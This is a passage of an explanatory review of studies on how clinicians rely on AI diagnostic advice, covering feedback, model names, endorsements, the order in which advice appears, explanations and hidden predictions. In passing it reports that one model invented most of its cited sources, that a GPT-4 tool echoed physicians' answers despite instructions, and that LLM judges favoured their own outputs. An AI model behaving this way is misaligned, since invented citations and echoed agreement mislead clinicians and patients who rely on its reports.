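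The radiologists' opinion of the AI did not improve either. On a five-point scale, their average trust was 3 after the first study and 2.5 after the second, and their rating of its accuracy fell from 2.4 to 2.1. With only eight people, these declines could be due to chance, but one would not expect them from people who had just read that the AI was more accurate than they were. Several comments concerned specific weaknesses, such as poor performance in one region of the prostate, so a few memorable mistakes may have influenced the radiologists more than the overall performance figures did.

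The totals were also weaker evidence of the AI's advantage than they look. In the first study, a radiologist disagreed with the AI on about 23 scans on average, and the AI was right on about 14 of them. An AI no better than the radiologist would do at least that well by chance about one time in five. The advantage is clearer across all eight radiologists combined, but the feedback page showed each of them only their own results.

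Copying the AI would not necessarily have been the best response either. In the first study, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' AI-assisted answers was right on 73.3% of scans, significantly better than the AI, so the radiologists knew something that the AI's predictions didn't capture. In the second study, the vote did no better than the AI (75.0% against 76.0%).

### Asking physicians to judge the AI themselves

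Hospitals that can't provide feedback could instead ask doctors to think about the AI's reliability in each case. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this in a quasi-experiment with 20 physicians at a Japanese university. Each physician read 20 medical histories, recorded from real patients by a program called AI Monshin, and had three minutes per case. The program also listed ten possible diagnoses for each patient, and the researchers chose the cases so that half the lists contained the correct diagnosis.

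All 20 physicians suggested up to three diagnoses per case. Ten of them also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list. These ten gave the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, and the other ten did in 46%. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points better with the question to 13 points worse, so a large benefit from asking it is unlikely.

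The physicians often failed to notice when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. They said it was there in 64 of 100 judgments when it was missing, compared with 87 of 100 when it was present. Afterwards, physicians who had answered the question about the AI's reliability put its accuracy at 72.5%, which was further from the true figure of 50% than the other group's estimate of 45%. The difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.12).

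Physicians diagnosed the patient correctly in 54.5% of cases when they judged the AI's list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they didn't. The association held after Sakamoto and colleagues accounted for how common and how typical the disease was. But a physician who already knows what is wrong with the patient can easily check whether it is on the list, so the association doesn't show that judging the AI better leads to better diagnoses.

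The question gave physicians no new information about the AI. They had to judge its list with the same knowledge they were using to make the diagnosis, so they were likely to misjudge it in the cases where they most needed help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found the same difficulty among lay people, who adjusted to an AI adviser's quality only when they learned the right answers. A stated figure would have given the Japanese physicians some outside evidence. The AI's list had contained the right diagnosis for 45% of the 381 patients from whom the researchers drew their cases.

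### Good and bad advice from language models

Experts can recognise more of a tool's errors without waiting for the outcome. A team at Seoul National University Hospital studied this in 2026 with ten readers and 100 chest-imaging cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, each reader first worked alone, then received suggestions with written reasons from one of two language models, assigned at random. One model was right in 76% of cases and the other in 27%.

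AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5, the better of the two models, worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself. GPT-5's accuracy in this study would therefore not apply to a hospital that gave it raw scans.

Readers who learned the right answers would notice within a few cases that the weaker model was often wrong, since it erred almost three times in four. Without those answers, they have to judge each suggestion by its content, and good writing can mislead them. The researchers rated the quality of the models' reasons and found that better reasons lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one (1.71). In one case, a model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung,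 for a synovial sarcoma and explained its answer persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and readers who were more confident in their own answer also accepted fewer. Both results come from only ten readers and a radiology society's published teaching cases, which are probably harder than everyday work. The results agree with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. A less experienced doctor recognises fewer of a tool's errors, so she probably depends more on its stated accuracy and will take longer to notice if that figure is wrong for her hospital.

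## What the model's name and source label change

A doctor who sees the label "AI-generated, GPT-4o, approved by the national radiology society" learns that the advice came from an AI, which model produced it, and who endorsed it. Each of these three disclosures could affect her decision for a different reason. Several experiments have compared an "AI" label with a human one, but very few have tested how model names or endorsements affect clinicians.

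A model's name and version are useful to a doctor when she can use them to look up how the model did in tests on patients like hers, which faults other users have reported, and whether the supplier has updated it since. Without that information, the name may only remind her of the model's reputation on other tasks, such as passing licensing exams or drafting letters, which is weak evidence of how well it reads a scan.

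### The same advice from an "AI" and a "radiologist"

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians identical advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the US and Canada. Each physician saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, and each physician received six accurate and two inaccurate ones. The physicians rated the quality of each piece of advice and then gave their own final diagnosis.

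Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference was 0.53 points, about half the 1.00-point difference between accurate and inaccurate advice. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the labels (0.22 points, p = 0.17).

The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Wrong advice harmed performance under both labels. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

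The radiologists therefore rated the AI's advice lower, but the experiment detected no difference in how much they followed it. A hospital that saw only their ratings would have expected them to under-rely on the tool. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that radiologists gave the ratings they thought others would approve of.

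Average accuracy could hide an effect of the label. If a label makes physicians follow advice more often, they will do better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out. A better test is whether the label affected accuracy differently depending on the quality of the advice. That difference was not significant for radiologists (p = 0.39) or for the other physicians (p = 0.11). But each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than none.

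A label can probably change reliance in other circumstances, since the Danish physicians revised their estimates much less after an AI result than after a dipstick result with the same error rates. They had nothing to check the result against, while the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study could look at the X-ray themselves.

Trying to change radiologists' general attitude to AI has not clearly changed their decisions either. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms with a suggestion for each breast from a supposed AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. In one of the two experiments, radiologists first watched a video about the potential of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or watched no video. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

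Across both experiments, radiologists rated 78% of breasts correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The researchers divided the 92 radiologists into seven groups averaging about 13 people, so they could have detected only a large effect of the videos. The videos were also about medical AI in general, and a warning that this tool tended to miss a certain kind of tumour might have worked better.

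Lay readers' trust ratings moved in the same direction as the radiologists' quality ratings. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people without a medical background each read 12 answers to health questions. Their trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 for answers labelled as human-written and 3.67 for answers labelled as AI-generated. Each answer had one label for some participants and the other for the rest, so the content was the same overall. The real author made a bigger difference in the opposite direction, with answers from GPT-4o scoring 3.85 and answers from human professionals 3.62.

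Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the label when it was "human" and more at the answer when it was "AI". If doctors do the same, an AI label might prompt them to check the advice more carefully. But Sun and colleagues measured only trust and attention, so it is unclear whether looking more at the answer helped anyone notice a mistake.

### From "AI" to a particular model

Telling people which AI gave the advice may change less than telling them it came from an AI at all. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient got health advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The researchers described ChatGPT as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

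Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice on cholesterol and chest pain at 3.53 out of 5 on average. The AI nurse's advice scored 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21, but the difference between these two could easily be chance. The researchers had expected the AI nurse to benefit from its medical training. They suggest that ChatGPT's fame may have made up for its lack of specialisation. If so, its name added credibility without good reason. But each participant saw only one source, and people who compare two tools side by side might give more weight to specialisation.

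The average also hides differences between people. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but there was no such association for ChatGPT. A model's name could also affect doctors in opposite ways, depending on what they already think of the model, and the average alone would not show this.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' ratings of language models when they knew the source and when they didn't. In the first stage, five physicians at an Israeli hospital each put five real clinical problems to GPT-4o, o1 (an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning) and OpenEvidence (a tool designed for medical questions), and rated the answers. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new problems and received four answers to each, one from each model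 and one from a human researcher, without knowing which was which.

The models' answers had a median score of 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). More than the model's name changed between the stages, so the equal medians don't show that knowing the name makes no difference.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Known | Hidden |
| Clinical problems | 25 | 25 different ones |
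| Who questioned the models | The physicians, with up to ten questions per problem | Trained researchers |
| Format of the answers | As the model produced them | Standardised |
| Human answers included | No | Yes |

Any of these changes could have raised or lowered the scores and cancelled out an effect of the name. For example, 99% of the real sources cited in the first stage were relevant to the case, compared with 86% in the second. If physicians valued relevant sources, they should have rated the first-stage answers higher, so equal scores could mean that knowing where the answers came from made them more critical. This is only a possibility, because their satisfaction was barely related to the quality of the citations.

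The first stage can't show the effect of individual names either, because each name came with a different answer. The researchers chose physicians with no experience of language models, to avoid existing preferences. That makes sense for a study of satisfaction, but these physicians probably had weaker opinions about GPT-4o or OpenEvidence than doctors who use such tools every day. There were also only five of them, so one person's taste could noticeably affect the result.

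In the blinded stage, physicians rated the human answers higher than the models' answers for reliability, new information and clarity, though not significantly higher overall (p = 0.10). They knew that one of the four answers was human but not which one, so the label is unlikely to explain these differences.

### How much physicians can tell without a name

A name matters less if doctors can judge a model from its answers. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians evaluated written analyses of nine clinical cases. Each case had six analyses from language models and three from physicians. The researchers edited the analyses into a uniform style and attributed them to numbered "analysts". The evaluators ranked the analyses and scored each one on seven criteria, including whether the questions put to the patient were logical, whether the diagnosis was accurate and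 whether the plan would be acceptable in practice.

The researchers combined these scores into a measure of how capable each model seemed, and compared it with the model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark based on real clinical cases. Physicians generally saw models with higher benchmark accuracy as more capable, although the gains in perceived capability became smaller at higher accuracies. The curve Xu and colleagues fitted matches the data closely (R² = 0.97), but its exact shape means little, because a flexible curve would be expected to fit closely with only six models.

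The physicians could therefore recognise better models without knowing their names. But the screen showed them the correct diagnosis beside each analysis, which a doctor treating a patient doesn't have. The physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study had no such help. They were about equally satisfied with o1 and OpenEvidence, even though 65% of the sources o1 cited did not exist and all of OpenEvidence's did. They could have used the model's name as a warning if someone had already tested the models' citations and published the results.

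Xu and colleagues' rankings also show how a good overall reputation can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best overall of the nine analysts, and Qwen3-235B came seventh. In one case, however, Qwen3-235B had an average rank of 2.5 (1 is best) and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.7. A doctor who chose between those two answers by model name would probably have picked the lower-ranked one.

Benchmark accuracy also doesn't cover everything physicians look for. In their rankings, they gave the most weight to whether an analysis was acceptable in practice, then to the logic of its questions, and then to the accuracy of its diagnosis. DiagnosisArena scores only the diagnosis. One evaluator criticised a model for recommending large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, without allowing for the weakened heart. A model could make that mistake and still earn a high benchmark score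 by naming the right disease.

### Developers, endorsements and logos

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists with AI experience at a Dutch and a Swiss hospital. Sixteen said that the institution behind an AI tool affects their trust in it, and they preferred universities, hospitals and other non-commercial developers to private companies. Adoption by well-known hospitals, endorsement by a major radiology society and European certification raised their trust further.

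These preferences are partly reasonable. Certification means somebody has examined the product, and a respected hospital may have tested it before buying. But neither shows how well the tool works in another hospital, and a hospital can buy a poor tool, as many did with the first Epic Sepsis Model. Two of the radiologists sensibly said that a developer's reputation might persuade them to try a system, but that they would base adoption on its accuracy and reliability.

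Lay users interviewed for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (2025) also said they would trust a health app more if a doctor recommended it or a regulator approved it. But Gaube and colleagues' study of radiologists showed that people's opinion of a source doesn't always predict how far they follow its advice.

Some endorsements are weak evidence of accuracy. Op-Med's *Are You Falling for AI's Journal Halo Effect?*, an opinion essay by a member of the physicians' network Doximity, argues that doctors rate AI answers more favourably when the screen shows a prestigious medical journal's logo. The logo reflects a business agreement. A language model assembled the answer from fragments of published papers, and the journal's reviewers have never seen it. The essay offers no data, and Doximity sells its own clinical AI product.

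The argument is sound, but it doesn't support the essay's further claim that a journal partnership gives doctors no information about the accuracy of an answer. A partnership might improve a tool's answers by giving it access to full articles that its competitors can't read. Only a test of the answers would show whether it does.

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which describing a tool's origins had little effect on 420 US family and internal medicine physicians. The physicians read about a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and a fictional tool, MedAssist, that recommended for or against treatment. A short description explained how the hospital used the tool and which patient records it drew on. A longer one added where developers had built and trained it, what data they had used,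 and its AUC.

The extra information did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decision, or whether they thought MedAssist had improved that confidence or the patient's care. The largest difference was in confidence in the decision, which was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale with the longer description. That difference was significant before the researchers corrected for testing three outcomes (p = 0.024) but not after (p = 0.072). The extra information also did not significantly change whether physicians said they would prescribe, refer or use the tool in their practice.

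This experiment is one of the closest so far to testing the effect of showing doctors an AUC, but it added the AUC together with the other details, so the effect of the AUC alone remains unknown. A high AUC and an unfamiliar developer could have had opposite effects. Kim and colleagues also assigned the recommendations at random and did not score them as right or wrong, so the study can't show whether the information made reliance more appropriate. The tool had the same invented name in both versions, so the study did not test the effect of a famous name.

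Patients may respond differently from physicians. Kim and colleagues report that in their earlier study, a slightly more detailed description of an AI tool improved patients' comfort and confidence in its use. They suggest that physicians already receive so much information that a few more sentences make little immediate difference.

### An experiment on the name alone

No published experiment appears to have varied only a model's name and measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested the effect of names with language models as the judges. Eight models ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions, once with the names of the models that wrote them hidden and once with the names visible. The judges favoured their own answers both times, and showing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%, so most of it came from the text of the answers.

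*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) also tested false names and found much larger effects. In one comparison, the share of Gemini's votes going to text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. These results don't show how doctors would react, but the same method would work with them.

In such a trial, physicians would answer each question on their own, see an AI's answer and then have the chance to change theirs. The text of the AI's answer would be the same for everyone, and the researchers would randomly assign what appeared above it:

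- no name
- the name of the model that really wrote the answer
- the name of a more famous model
- an invented name

If the famous name only made physicians more likely to follow the model's advice, relative AI reliance would rise and relative self-reliance would fall. Including an invented name would test whether any name makes an answer more persuasive. A fifth group could see the real name with a short summary of the model's performance on similar cases, to test whether a name helps when it comes with relevant evidence.

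The researchers would need to ask before the trial which models each physician uses and trusts, since the same name could attract one physician and put off another. After the trial, they would need to ask whether anyone had doubted the label, because regular users may recognise a model's style, and then tell participants about the false names.

The trial would need many wrong AI answers to measure over-reliance well. If a name lowered relative self-reliance from 65% (about the level among the physicians who used CORA) to 55%, the trial would need roughly 370 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In all of these decisions, the physician would have to be right at first and the AI wrong. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study were of this kind. At that rate, with 16 questions per physician, each group would need about 360 physicians.

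If half of the AI's answers were wrong, about 66 physicians per group might be enough, assuming they were right on their own as often as CORA's users (71%). The true number would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar. A tool that is wrong half the time could also make physicians suspicious, so the researchers would have to weigh a smaller trial against a more realistic tool.

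### Hiding the name or keeping it traceable

Hospitals could prevent any effect of reputation by hiding the model's name from clinicians. This is clearly worth doing when they choose between tools, because doctors can score two models' answers to the same cases without knowing which is which. Ben Shitrit and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital should have somebody check the citations separately, because it can't tell from the doctors' satisfaction which citations are invented.

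Hiding the name during patient care is harder to justify. There is no direct evidence yet that model names distort clinicians' decisions, but the need to identify models is well established. For example, both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model are in use, so a doctor who has read about the improved one needs to know which version produced an alert.

A model's name without a version number is often too vague for clinicians to know which test results apply. "ChatGPT" has referred to a series of models, and a test of one may not apply to the next. Ben Shitrit and colleagues note that findings about a single version of a language model are relevant only for a short time. Even test results for the exact version may not apply if a hospital has retrained the model on its own patients' data or changed its threshold, since either can alter the results doctors see.

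However, a hospital can keep results traceable without displaying the model's name prominently. It can store the model, version, threshold and date with every result and let clinicians open these details when they want them. If a supplier discovers that one version misses small bleeds on scans from a particular machine, the hospital can find every patient whose scan that version analyzed and have a radiologist check those scans again. A doctor who notices a strange result can report it against the right version, even if she never saw the name while making her decision.

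Where disclosure rules allow it, this arrangement would keep most of the benefits of a name and make reputation less likely to sway a decision. It would work less well for tools that doctors open themselves, such as ChatGPT or OpenEvidence, because the doctors already know which product they are using. For these tools, the hospital could still display the version and link to its test results on the relevant task.

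## Showing advice later, or case by case, to limit anchoring

Hospitals can also limit anchoring on the AI's answer by changing when it appears or what appears beside it. Anchoring is a different problem from the general willingness to defer to the AI that a headline accuracy figure may create.

Anchoring affects one case at a time. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 70%" before she looks at an X-ray may go straight to the cloudy patch that fits pneumonia and look less carefully at the heart. Reading that the tool has an AUC of 0.91 may make her more willing to defer to it in general, and so to give its answers more weight in every case, even when she sees them after making up her own mind.

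A high accuracy figure could also make anchoring stronger. Suppose the radiologist would estimate a 20% chance of pneumonia on her own, the AI estimates 70%, and she moves 30% of the way from her estimate towards the AI's. If she reads the X-ray first, she ends at 35%. If she sees the AI's estimate first, it might pull her own estimate up to 35% before she adjusts for the advice. Moving 30% of the remaining distance would then take her to about 46%.

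Now suppose she moves halfway towards the advice because the AI's stated accuracy is high. If she reads the X-ray first, she ends at 45%. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may also search less carefully for signs that it is wrong, so her own reading might drift to 50% and she ends at 60%. Knowing the stated accuracy then shifts her final estimate by 10 points when she reads the X-ray first and by about 14 when she sees the AI's answer first.

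None of the experiments below tested this link, which would require varying both the stated accuracy and the order of advice. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, write that wrong results will "presumably" influence radiologists more when they see the system as more accurate. But the researchers told every radiologist the same thing about accuracy.

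### Before or after the first reading

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied when to show AI advice, with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

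When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had its advice from the start marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who read the X-ray first. That difference is weak evidence on its own (one-sided p = 0.07). Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold is more informative, because the AI gave them almost the same probability and they otherwise differed only in whether the triangle appeared.

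| AI's confidence | Marked present, AI from the start | Marked present, own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

In the researchers' statistical model, the triangle raised the chance of marking a finding by 24 percentage points when it was shown from the start and by 11 points when it appeared later (p < 0.01). The timing made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

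Reading first did not make the radiologists better at using the AI. On findings that experts usually agree about, when the AI was right, they were right slightly less often than the other group (94% against 96%), and when it was wrong, they were right slightly more often (66% against 62%). They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They may have anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's.

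Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians in 2024 and 2025. The physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and point out disagreements. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

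Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, such as medical databases, and 82% after also seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. This 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better for AI first). But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

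This result doesn't show that anchoring is harmless, because the AI scored 87% on its own and anchoring on its answers usually improved physicians' scores. The trial did not separate good advice from bad, but after physicians saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The physicians' answers also anchored the AI's. Physicians seeking a second opinion pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions not to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the input included them, and 3% when it did not. A physician who treats this agreement as independent confirmation is counting her own opinion twice. Software could prevent this by generating the AI's answer from the case alone and hiding it until the physician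 has committed to her own.

### Saved results and a box on the image

Bernstein and colleagues kept the order the same and changed how they presented the AI's results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw "normal" or "abnormal" results that they believed came from real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 wrong. Before each of these three sessions, the radiologists heard that the program had an AUC above 0.85.

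The table shows how often they made a mistake on those 12 X-rays. It leaves out one radiologist who suspected the real purpose of the study.

| | Missed cancer when the AI said "normal" | Unneeded scan when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result saved in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result saved, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

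Wrong AI results did harm in every version. Radiologists recommended fewer unneeded scans when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result (p = 0.03), and the researchers suspect radiologists were reluctant to disagree with a result on file. The box reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04), even though it never appeared on the X-rays where the AI had missed one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the "abnormal" X-rays and left them more attention for the rest.

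These comparisons between displays rest on only 20 readings per session (five radiologists and four missed cancers), so the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times. The increase in errors compared with no AI is much larger and harder to dismiss.

Outside the experiment, deleting results would also stop a hospital from tracing the patients affected by a faulty version.

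### Which results are wrong

The radiologists had been told the true AUC of the simulated results, 0.87. Four of the 41 "normal" results and eight of the 49 "abnormal" ones were wrong. The AUC gave the radiologists reason to expect mistakes, but it was the same for all 90 X-rays, so they couldn't use it to tell which results were wrong.

A confidence score for each case can help if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 cases right and a doctor working alone gets 70 right. The tool's confidence score is high in 60 cases, of which it gets 57 right, and low in the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. If the doctor follows the tool when the score is high and uses her own judgement otherwise, and she is still right in 70% of the low-score cases, she gets 57 + 28 = 85 cases right, more than either alone.

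If the score is uninformative, the same strategy gives her fewer correct answers than copying the tool every time. If the tool is right in 80% of both groups, she gets 48 + 28 = 76 correct answers instead of 80. She also gains less from the strategy if the cases that are hard for the tool are hard for her too.

A language model's confidence can be nearly useless for predicting whether its answer is right. For the experiment in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 817 exam questions about prescribing and got 73.4% right. Of the 15% of answers in which it was most confident, 74.4% were right.

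### Explanations for good and bad advice

Khanna and colleagues gave 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, 15 of these questions each. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice, and divided the points again. Some saw a single recommendation and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also read a short explanation. The table shows the average probability students assigned to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

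| What the students saw | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One recommendation, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Two choices with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Across both formats, explanations raised the figure by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the study, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points in its summary, although its tables contain the same averages.

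Explanations increased over-reliance on the AI but reduced under-reliance. They did the most harm to students who had been right at first. After wrong advice, these students still chose the right drug 35.7% of the time without an explanation, but only 21.3% of the time with one. Explanations most helped students who had been wrong at first. After correct advice, these students chose the right drug 74.6% of the time without an explanation and 88.4% of the time with one.

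Without an explanation, students who saw probabilities resisted wrong advice better than those who did not (18.2% against 10.4%), but adding an explanation removed most of that advantage. Some of the advantage may have come from seeing the AI's second choice, which could be the right drug, rather than from seeing its uncertainty. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, because adding an explanation reduced resistance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. Judging by the published standard errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

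All the students had read that the advice came from "ChatGPT 4", that its accuracy was above 70%, and that it might be wrong. Persuasive explanations still misled them, even though the accuracy figure was true. The experiment can't show whether the figure made them more cautious or more trusting, because every student saw it.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' revisions. With explanations, the required accuracy was 88% when the advice was right and 79% when it was wrong, compared with a true accuracy of 73%. The 88% figure isn't clear evidence of over-reliance, since a student who recognises the right drug when she reads the explanation has good reason to be more than 73% sure. The 79% figure is more worrying, because it means students gave wrong advice more weight than the AI's accuracy justified.

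An explanation can help a clinician judge the advice only if bad advice tends to come with a bad explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays. Written explanations led to over-reliance. Participants were more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong but its explanation contained correct information, and they did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors.

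Explanations that specialists can check against what they see may work better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that points out the features dermatologists look for in a skin lesion. The system raised clinicians' trust and confidence in their own diagnosis but not their accuracy. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = 0.013).

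Expertise also mattered in a larger study of skin conditions that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The study included 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, according to its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists the four displays: a prediction and confidence score alone, with similar images, with a heat map of the important areas, or with an explanation by a language model.

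The language model's explanations affected lay people most. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that they improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, so Khanna and colleagues' results may overstate the harm to practising doctors.

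The physicians were less resistant to the AI's recommendation, and deferred to it more, when it came before their own judgement. This deference was strongest when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation, which suggests that making advice more persuasive can strengthen anchoring. A high stated accuracy might do the same, but the effect may not carry over, because an accuracy figure doesn't give the reader reasons to see the case differently, as an explanation does.

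### Hiding unreliable predictions

If a hospital can tell which predictions are likely to be wrong, it can hide them. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes, and chose treatments.

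Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with an AI model. The model made 135 predictions, and on 28 of them it was right only about 10% of the time. Some clinicians saw all the predictions, while others saw "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. The table shows how clinicians did on the diagnoses covered by the 28 predictions.

| | Correct | Condition absent but diagnosed | Condition present but missed |
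|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Mostly wrong predictions shown | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Predictions hidden | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% when they worked alone. That difference could be due to chance. They also left 35% more conditions untreated, a statistically significant increase.

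Some clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message. The visible predictions may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Fatigue or practice could also have contributed, since everyone judged the cases without AI first.

The trade-off would be better for a hospital that already shows every prediction. Hiding the bad predictions cut false diagnoses from 43% to 21%, while missed conditions rose only from 44% to 46%. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants seemed to benefit most. Wrong predictions had lowered their accuracy by 21 points, compared with 6 for physicians, though the study was too small to test that difference.

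The researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the correct diagnoses, which no hospital can do in advance. Even so, about three of the 28 hidden predictions were right, and about ten of those still shown were wrong. A real system would do worse. If it relied on a confidence score as uninformative as GPT-4o's, it would hide almost as large a share of the right predictions as of the wrong ones.

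### Time, missed disease and lost correct advice

| Method | Time | Missed disease | Correct advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads first | No clear increase for the veterinary radiologists; possibly 1 to 1.5 minutes per case for Everett and colleagues' physicians | Veterinary radiologists missed 17% of findings, against 16% with AI from the start | They rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI's |
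| Box around suspicious areas | Probably little | Fewer cancers missed | None apparent; radiologists also found more of the cancers that the AI had flagged |
| Written explanation | Time to read it | Probably lower when the AI is right and higher when it is wrong | Less than without an explanation |
| Hiding unreliable predictions | Nothing extra to read, but clinicians rated cases as slightly harder | Higher than with no AI | Any correct predictions that the system hides |

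Physicians may take longer when they read a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In Everett and colleagues' study, they took 688 seconds per case when the AI's opinion came second and 631 seconds when it came first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

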